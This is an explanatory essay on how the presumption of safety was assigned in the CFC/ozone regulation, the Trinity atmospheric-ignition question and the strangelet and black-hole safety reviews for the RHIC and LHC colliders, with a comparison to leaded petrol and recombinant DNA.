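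The ban was easier because substitutes already existed. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs, though flammable, and pumps worked for many products even if they sprayed less evenly. When the agencies proposed the ban in 1977, the CPSC estimated that it would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans Americans bought each year. Most of the others already used different propellants. According to the Federal Register (1993), the ban reduced the use of CFCs in American sprays by about 95 percent and cut the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half. Sales had been falling before 1978, so the ban probably did not cause all of that reduction.

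In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Spray cans and the perils of environmental dissent* described the American approach as "guilty-until-proved-innocent". That description fits the demand that pesticide makers justify their propellants, but it exaggerates the overall change. CFCs stayed on sale for four years after the warning, while the government assembled a case against them. The main change was in the standard of proof, because regulators accepted a well-supported prediction in place of measured harm. Lovelock, whose measurements had started the investigation, accepted that a ban might eventually be necessary but thought the danger was still too unclear to justify one.

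### Why the remaining uses escaped

The EPA had planned to examine refrigerants and foams by June 1978, and later expected to decide in 1979 whether to control them. In October 1980 it proposed freezing American production of CFCs and letting companies trade permits to use them. Rabin, a law professor who had worked at the EPA, reports in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* that the industry wanted the government to do nothing until somebody had measured a significant loss of ozone caused by CFCs. He noted that such measurements might arrive only after emissions had passed a tolerable level.

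The freeze never took effect. The 1977 law had not changed, but preventing each pound of emissions would now cost much more. A refrigerator designed for one CFC could not usually run on another chemical, and the most familiar alternatives, such as ammonia, were toxic. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further rules. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the public largely lost interest once the spray cans were gone, and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to the EPA staff who wanted to go further.

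Acting alone would also have achieved little, because by 1980 the United States produced only about a third of world emissions. The EPA calculated that if other countries did nothing and everyone's emissions levelled off in 1990, an immediate 70 percent cut in American emissions would reduce eventual ozone loss from 32 percent to 26 percent. Sweden banned most CFC sprays and Canada was reducing them, but the large European producers agreed only to a partial cut in sprays and a freeze on production capacity. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) had listed doubts about the theory, including its use of one-dimensional models, which represent height but not latitude or longitude.

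European companies had a commercial reason to prefer waiting. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost about 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban, while their rivals in Britain and France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Benedick recalls that company executives often sat on European delegations, and that the Americans once came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

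The predictions were changing too. These figures are for the eventual loss if emissions stayed constant at the level of the 1970s:

| Year | Forecast by | Eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Federal task force | about 7% |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% (range 5–28%) |
| 1981 | European scientific workshop | about 10% |
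| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because laboratories kept finding new reactions and remeasuring the speed of known ones. The 1984 estimate was still within the Academy's 1976 range, so it should not have greatly surprised anyone who had taken that range seriously. But the falling figures made further regulation look less urgent. They were also based on constant emissions, while demand for CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam was growing. In 1979 the Academy had estimated that if emissions kept growing by 7 percent a year, there was a three-in-four chance of eventually losing more than 30 percent of the ozone.

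The renewed presumption of safety led DuPont to stop funding research on substitutes. The company had identified several possible replacements by 1980, but they were more expensive and needed years of toxicity tests and new equipment. Without regulation, customers had no reason to pay more. The lack of research made later restrictions harder, because opponents could truthfully say that substitutes were not ready.

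### What the Antarctic measurements changed

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay, their station in Antarctica, was dropping each spring to about 40 percent below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. Benedick says American satellites had missed the loss because their software rejected readings so far below the predictions. NASA scientists have since said the software flagged the readings for checking and did not discard them. In either case, researchers first suspected the instruments because the models had predicted gradual losses of a few percent.

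The models had left out chemistry on the surfaces of clouds. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of Antarctic winter. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which normally keep chlorine from attacking ozone, react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas (ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃). When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Accounting for chlorine nitrate had nearly halved the forecast ozone loss in 1976, but over Antarctica the compound helped cause a far larger loss.

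Scientists did not yet agree on this explanation in 1985 and 1986. Some thought unusual winds or changes in the sun might have caused the hole. Before they agreed, the hole had already led environmental groups to call for immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, to argue that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

DuPont changed its position in September 1986. It said in a public statement that it had opposed more regulation because ozone would decline slowly, world production was not growing, and research would probably provide answers before any harm occurred. Production had since returned to its mid-1970s peak, and the company now expected the uncertainties to last for many years. Because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, DuPont concluded that it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions.

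DuPont still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, but it no longer treated uncertainty as a reason to let emissions grow. Its scientists had run their own models that summer and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario in which production grew. The company also had a financial reason to favour a worldwide limit. Maxwell and Briscoe report that CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little profit, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few firms could make them. Nobody would buy the substitutes in large quantities unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. DuPont said it could introduce substitutes in about five years with the right incentives.

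### Signing the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), they agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998. They also agreed to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992.

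The negotiators knew that CFCs were accumulating, that chlorine destroyed ozone, and that something was destroying ozone over Antarctica every spring, but they did not know whether CFCs were responsible. Benedick says that most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly and that the negotiators did not rely on it. Thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the few available measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease.

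The treaty was therefore precautionary, though it rested on much better evidence than regulators had in 1975. Panels of experts would also regularly review the science and the available substitutes so that governments could adjust the cuts.

While delegates were in Montreal in September 1987 to finish negotiating the Montreal Protocol, scientists were flying instruments into the Antarctic stratosphere on a converted spy plane and a DC-8. About two weeks after the treaty was signed, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the deepest ozone loss yet. An international panel then re-examined all the earlier measurements. In March 1988 it reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere since 1969, and concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic hole.

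The northern losses reached 3 percent in some places. Scientists could detect a loss smaller than the 5 to 10 percent the task force had thought necessary because they now had longer records and better ways to remove natural variation. Still, this evidence came nearly fourteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

### DuPont keeps its promise, eventually

In late February 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s and asked it to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March, writing that "at the moment, scientific evidence does not point to the need" for dramatic reductions. Three weeks later, just after the panel reported, the company announced that it would aim to phase out CFCs completely (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). DuPont's own analysis showed that the Montreal cuts would still allow the rate of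 ozone destruction to more than double over the next century.

DuPont supplied a quarter of the world's CFCs and was giving up annual sales of about $600 million. Company officials denied that the senators' letter influenced them. The timing suggests that the new evidence mattered a good deal, while the prospect of selling substitutes made it much easier to accept. In practice, "reputable evidence" had meant a measured loss of ozone and strong proof that CFCs could cause it. If regulators had applied the same standard to spray cans in 1978, they would have had to wait another ten years.

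Governments then strengthened the treaty several times. Scientists had found that stabilising chlorine levels in the atmosphere would leave the Antarctic hole in place permanently, so the cuts had to go much further than those agreed in 1987. By 2005 the treaty covered more than 90 chemicals, up from the original eight, and more than 180 countries had ratified it. Wealthier countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch away from these chemicals.

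### The world without controls

In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a "world avoided", in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060 sunburning ultraviolet light in northern summers had more than doubled in strength.

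The simulation gives a better idea of how dangerous the chemicals were than of how much the treaty achieved compared with a later one, because it is hard to believe that governments would never have acted. The simulated losses were far larger than any forecast from the 1970s, partly because the model included continued growth and the reactions on cloud particles. A 2015 study led by Martin Chipperfield at the University of Leeds covered a shorter period and depended less on distant projections. It estimated that the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013 without the treaty.

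The ozone layer is now recovering. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep their current policies. CFC-12 released from a spray can in the 1970s can remain in the atmosphere for about a century.

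## What did physicists have to show before a bomb test or a collider run?

Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol as scientists learned more about ozone, but nobody could correct a mistake after an experiment that destroyed the Earth. Physicists have faced the fear that an experiment might do this at least three times: before the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, in 1945; before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000; and before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Each time, they had to rely on calculations and on evidence from similar events in nature before going ahead.

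### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller raised the question in 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build nuclear weapons. He was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat from splitting heavy atoms would make light atoms fuse and release far more energy. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse, and air is mostly nitrogen. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the scientists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

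Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller then had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. In August 1946, a year after Trinity, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report.

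The physicists reasoned that a fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, fusion would produce fast-moving nuclei, which would share their energy with electrons. The electrons would radiate much of that energy away, and because air is transparent to this radiation, most of it would escape without heating the air nearby. The physicists had to determine whether fusion could, at any temperature, produce energy faster than radiation carried it away.

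Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused every time they touched, and that each fusion released about as much energy as any likely reaction could. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature they considered.

In a comment printed in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the ratio of energy losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at one point, which the physicists found uncomfortably low. This happened only above 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. By their figures, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. That would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material,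 whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The physicists admitted that their argument had gaps. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they allowed for a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They also said that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation with newer physics, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein adds that, according to a study in the 1970s, igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb larger than anyone could build.

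### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in American Weekly. According to Kent, Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, but the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, about a ninth of the figure Kent reports.

It is unclear where either number came from. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, but it doesn't estimate the probability of disaster or give enough information to derive one. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. But when Kent asked him about it in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Kent thinks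 Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck in the three years before he died, though his silence is not strong evidence.

Bethe's certainty may have grown with time. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee only that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. But in 1991 he said he had been completely certain at Trinity, and had worried only that the bomb would not go off. He also said Compton had never seen the calculations, which would explain why Compton went on worrying.

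The three-in-a-million figure is therefore useless as an estimate, though people now also cite it in arguments about AI. If Compton said it, it does show what risk he considered tolerable. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton made this judgment during a war, and Nautilus reports that fear of a German bomb convinced him and Oppenheimer that they had to press ahead, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. But he also told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

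### The strangelet scare at Brookhaven

RHIC was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999 Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possible disaster, involving "strangelets", which he called "not plausible". Johnson's law review article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek's comment only increased press interest. The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

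Before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself to review the dangers. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), they concluded that existing evidence, compelling theory or both firmly excluded every proposed catastrophe, and they saw no reason to delay.

Physicists quickly dealt with two of the fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole. Some physicists had also speculated that empty space might be unstable, and that a violent enough collision could make it collapse into a different state, destroying everything as the change spread at the speed of light. But cosmic rays, which are fast-moving nuclei from space, had already collided at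 these energies far more often than the gold nuclei at RHIC ever would, without causing such a collapse.

Strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter, were harder to dismiss. Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, up and down, but theorists had suggested that matter containing a third type, the strange quark, might be more stable. A negatively charged strangelet could attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, and perhaps become negative again and absorb another. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how such a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth and might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

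Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for danger:

1. Strange matter must be stable in large amounts.
2. Very small strangelets must survive for at least a short time, because a collision could produce only small ones.
3. Collisions between heavy nuclei must be able to produce them.
4. The most stable strangelets must be negatively charged.

Experts thought each condition unlikely. Searches had found no strange matter, and theorists expected small lumps of it to be unstable. Experience at less powerful accelerators suggested that the chance of making a strangelet fell very quickly as its size increased. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make its charge positive. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom.

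### Using the Moon as a detector

The panel wanted evidence beyond theory, so it looked for natural collisions like those planned at RHIC. The Moon has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays, its surface contains iron, and iron nuclei are common in cosmic rays. Busza and colleagues estimated that cosmic-ray iron had struck lunar iron with enough energy for the comparison about 10^28 times in five billion years. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If RHIC could be expected to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should already have produced about 10^17 of them, but it has not turned into strange matter.

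Dar and colleagues at CERN noticed that the Moon might have survived only because any strangelets created there were moving too fast. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably smash into other nuclei and break up before it could absorb any. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest.

In a revised version of their report, Busza and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that strangelets were a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. Counting only iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy, the Moon had undergone about 2 × 10^22 collisions, equivalent after this adjustment to 2 × 10^16 at RHIC. Since the Moon survived, the chance that one RHIC collision would produce a dangerous strangelet should be less than about 1 in 2 × 10^16. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions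 gives a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000.

This is a risk bound, a figure that a probability is shown not to exceed, rather than an estimate of the probability. It depended heavily on which lunar collisions the panel counted as similar to RHIC's:

| Collisions on the Moon | Bound on the chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10^-11 |
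| Very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 |
| Very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | none |

The panel took the first bound most seriously because it thought lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. The cosmic-ray collisions most like RHIC's provided no assurance of safety, because very heavy nuclei are so rare in cosmic rays.

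Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays, which occasionally meet almost head-on in space, like particles in a collider. A strangelet from such a collision could be slow enough to survive. It would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star, then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae every thousand years. They assumed that strangelets caused no more than half of these, and calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 10^-19 per RHIC collision. Over ten years of running, that limit came to 2 × 10^-8, or 1 in 50 million. If strangelets consumed stars and planets very slowly, the limit was a hundred times higher.

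They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their own figures do not support that statement, because a risk of up to 2 × 10^-9 a year over 500 million years is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

### A bound that allows 120 deaths

Kent asked whether a bound of 2 × 10^-8 was low enough. That is about an American's chance of dying from a shark attack in a given year. But destroying the Earth would have killed about 6 billion people, and 2 × 10^-8 × 6 billion = 120, so a risk at the bound has the same expected deaths as an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The panel's bound of 10^-5 allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought governments would never have approved RHIC if they had known it would kill 120 members of the public, whatever it taught them about physics.

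The CERN group's leader, Alvaro de Rújula, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But insurers and safety regulators routinely multiply probabilities by losses, and people who dislike gambling with lives should consider a small chance of everyone dying at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number. A better objection is that the result, 120 expected deaths, is not a forecast. Kent stressed this himself, and said the risk was exactly zero if physicists' current theories were right. He was testing only whether the evidence from the Moon and stars was enough by itself.

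Kent based a suitable limit on British policy on radioactive waste. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year, even though a typical accident would kill fewer than ten. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five, so the same policy implies a limit of about 10^-15 per year for destroying the world. The bound from supernovae was about 2 million times higher. Kent's rough calculation including future generations, which assumed that humanity might otherwise last as long as the Earth, lowered the limit to about 10^-22.

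These ceilings ignore the benefits of an experiment, such as a discovery that saves many lives. Kent accepted that weighing the benefits against the risks might justify a higher limit. He thought this could make a risk acceptable but not negligible, which was the word officials had used.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk would be acceptable if smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, perhaps 10^-9 per year. Kent objected that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die naturally. That seems right, although natural risks are useful for conveying the size of a small probability. Neither laboratory had chosen a limit on acceptable risk before it asked whether the experiments were safe.

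### What the panel withdrew

The original Brookhaven report expressed much more confidence than the revised one, although its bounds were ten times weaker. Two of those bounds were 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, which the panel said still left "a comfortable margin of error". A 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth amounts to 600,000 expected deaths.

Kent later suggested how such capable physicists could have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to produce a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have produced at least 10,000 and would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but not a 1 in 10,000 risk. At that level of risk, the Moon would have produced one dangerous strangelet on average and would have had a 37 percent chance (e^-1) of producing none, so its survival is only weak evidence against such a risk.

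After Kent wrote to them, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions of their bounds. In the new version, they wrote that they did "not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit" on the probability of catastrophe. They also conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to start absorbing matter at RHIC but decay long before it could join a star, in which case the argument from supernovae would fail. The argument from the Moon would fail if strangelets were produced in a sufficiently odd pattern.

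Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further gaps. Strangelets in space might turn harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, or the energy from their decays might speed them up until they broke apart. Kent did not think either was likely, but he argued that although physicists can normally ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right, someone trying to rule out the end of the world cannot ignore even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. He recommended a method from disaster analysis, in which one team argues that a project is safe and another is paid to find flaws.

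The Brookhaven panel replied that it did not need the astronomical bounds, because theory alone excluded a dangerous strangelet. That conclusion would fail only if several well-supported arguments were all wrong. This case was much stronger than the one from the Moon, and most physicists found it convincing, but the laboratory had publicised a different one. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the original report, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version.

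### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A theoretical argument has no obvious error rate, so it is hard to say how much a reader should trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to think about this. A report that gives the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability if its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

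P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

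An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not particularly pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were examined as closely as those in the leading journals. The argument from supernovae had about 30 steps, so even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

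Nuclear physicists had already made a serious mistake in a calculation of this kind. In 1954 the designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC analysis that its authors and critics had missed. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if natural disasters of this kind destroyed nearly every planet, the few remaining observers would see an intact world and might conclude that they were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would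 live on planets that had formed earlier than the Earth. They calculated a risk below 10^-12 per year, so correcting the flaw made RHIC look safer.

The most uncertain number in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. A flaw in a proof that air will not burn does not mean that it will. If the reader in the example found a flaw and still put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the total would remain about one in a billion. This number is an input to the formula, and Ord and colleagues acknowledged that they had very little idea what it should be for a collider. Instead, they used the formula to work backwards. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought physicists should have to give reasons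 for believing it was that low.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that this argument would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answered that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. For a collider, physicists had at least described a mechanism that could lead to disaster. Ord and colleagues also noted that using several independent arguments can reduce the danger from a mistake in any one of them, which CERN attempted next.

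### Dead stars and the LHC

In 1999 the Brookhaven panel called it a "pipe dream" that any accelerator in the foreseeable future would reach the energies at which quantum effects of gravity matter. Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that current accelerators could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances. By 2001 theorists were suggesting that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes, and that physicists could use them to test Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate, which nobody had ever observed. Critics reasonably asked why a laboratory should assume for safety purposes that black holes evaporate when it also proposed to test whether they do.

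The usual answer, that cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce, had the same gap as the argument from the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while some of those made in the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. If the trapped black holes did not evaporate, they could begin to absorb matter.

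Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN, tried to close this gap in 2008. Ord and colleagues describe their case as three arguments in sequence, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

1. Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, which has nevertheless survived.
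3. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would also make them on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them.

A white dwarf packs about as much matter as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser, so a black hole trapped inside either could consume it quickly. Giddings and Mangano calculated that if black holes could destroy the Earth within its natural lifetime, they would also destroy these stars long before the stars reached the ages astronomers observe. Many white dwarfs are more than a billion years old. If the extra dimensions affected gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would destroy the Earth first.

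Giddings and Mangano's argument was a considerable improvement on those from 1999. They did not rely on Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate, and they used stars that could stop the black holes. They still needed assumptions about cosmic rays and about how black holes grow. They gave no probability of disaster, but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues praised the method but did not think it should settle the question, and wanted people from outside theoretical physics to help assess the remaining risk.

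The LHC also required a new assessment of strangelets. It would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and Dar and colleagues had calculated in 1999 that this made their safety margin about 50,000 times smaller. On the same worst-case assumptions, their upper bound on the risk over ten years would have risen from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in 1,000. They recommended finding better limits. By 2008, CERN's reviewers could use measurements from RHIC. These supported the view that such collisions are too hot to form large, fragile lumps of matter, and that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. CERN's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) thus drew partly on results from Brookhaven's experiment.

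### The critics go to court

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, whose letter had begun the dispute over RHIC, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the LHC until the government had done a proper safety review. They relied mainly on a law that requires the government to study the environmental effects of any major federal action. The court dismissed the case that September, about two weeks after the first beam circulated. It held that the LHC was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the project. The judge acknowledged that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but said that Congress had not passed the law to bring such debates into federal court.

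Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. The appeals court said that a person who sues must show a credible threat of harm, and that Wagner had offered only a speculative fear. The court also said he had failed to show that the American government would be responsible for the harm, or that an order against the government would stop a European laboratory.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar request in February 2010. A German woman living in Zurich argued that her government's duty to protect her life required it, as a member of CERN, to act against the experiments. The court refused to take up her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the harm could occur. General distrust of physical theory was not enough, and she needed to engage with the evidence against her position. The size of the feared damage, even the destruction of the Earth, did not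 excuse her from showing at least a conceivable connection to the experiments. The court worried that people could otherwise stop any research they disliked by inventing a suitable warning.

The German test was easier to meet in principle than Kehoe's demand for proof of actual harm. If courts had required such proof here, no complainant could have won. Under the German test, a complainant would have had to offer a plausible mechanism and then answer technical arguments by some of the world's leading physicists. None of these courts decided whether the LHC's safety case was sound or how small the risk needed to be.

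### Who had the presumption?

The experimenters had the benefit of the doubt in all three cases. The laboratories accepted some duty to answer critics, and once someone had described how an experiment might destroy the world, physicists tried to rule it out before starting, which Kehoe's rule would not have required. But nobody outside the projects could insist on a particular standard of proof, and an unconvinced critic had no practical way to stop the experiments.

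At Los Alamos, the small group building the bomb also judged whether it was safe to test, and the public did not know the question had been raised. Brookhaven's director chose his own panel, including the physicist whose letter had spread the alarm. The panel finished in about two months, with RHIC nearly ready to run. Johnson notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's competitor, which gave Brookhaven a reason to avoid one. The CERN physicists who wrote about RHIC supported it despite this rivalry, but they worked in the same field and were planning similar experiments. CERN chose mostly its own staff to assess the LHC, and a committee of outside scientists who advised CERN then reviewed their work.

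These experts were probably the best people to find an error in the physics, but they had no special ability to decide how much risk the public should bear, as the "comfortable margin" of 1 in 10,000 shows. Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to pay people with no stake in the result to do safety research well in advance.

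## Why did the presumption fall on different sides?

The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN kept the benefit of the doubt although their critics feared for the whole planet. The molecular biologists gave it up over a much smaller danger. This table compares the four disputes:

| Case | First presumption | Who chose it | What would have reversed it | Who paid for the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
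| Leaded petrol, 1923 | Safety | The makers, since no federal law applied | Proof of an "actual hazard" | Mostly the makers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazard, for listed experiments | Leading researchers, then NIH | Evidence that the hazards were small or containable | Mostly NIH, which also funded the experiments |
| CFCs, 1974 | Safety | Nobody in particular, after decades of sales | For regulators, a well-supported prediction of harm | Mostly governments |
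| Bomb test and colliders | Safety, after physicists had checked | The laboratories | A plausible danger that the physicists could not rule out | The laboratories and their governments |

Three of the four technologies were initially presumed safe, so recombinant DNA is the main exception to explain. The presumption ended within four years of the first warning for CFC sprays but lasted about fifty for leaded petrol.

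### Six possible explanations

People may presume that a product is safe once it is on sale, because a ban would take something away from them. By the time of the 1925 conference, leaded petrol had users who wanted to keep it. In the U.S. Public Health Service transcript, Commander E. E. Wilson of the Navy called it the only satisfactory fuel his aircraft had. CFCs had been on sale for decades, while gene splicing had no customers. The colliders fit this explanation worst, since they had no customers either. However, RHIC was nearly ready to run, and a finished machine may have much the same effect as an established product.

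A product can also be on sale because of the presumption. Yandell Henderson told the conference that in March 1922, eleven months before leaded petrol went on sale, its makers had asked him to investigate it. By his account, he said he would if he could work without being dictated to, and they dropped the matter.

The law explains more. In 1925, federal inspectors found very high pesticide residues on apples in the Philadelphia area. Morone and Woodhouse recount that New Jersey growers refused to clean the fruit, and that officials seized and destroyed it under a 1906 food law. Officials could do nothing comparable about leaded petrol, over which the Surgeon General had no power. Even the safety rules that followed the government's study of the fuel, *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, were only suggestions for the states to adopt.

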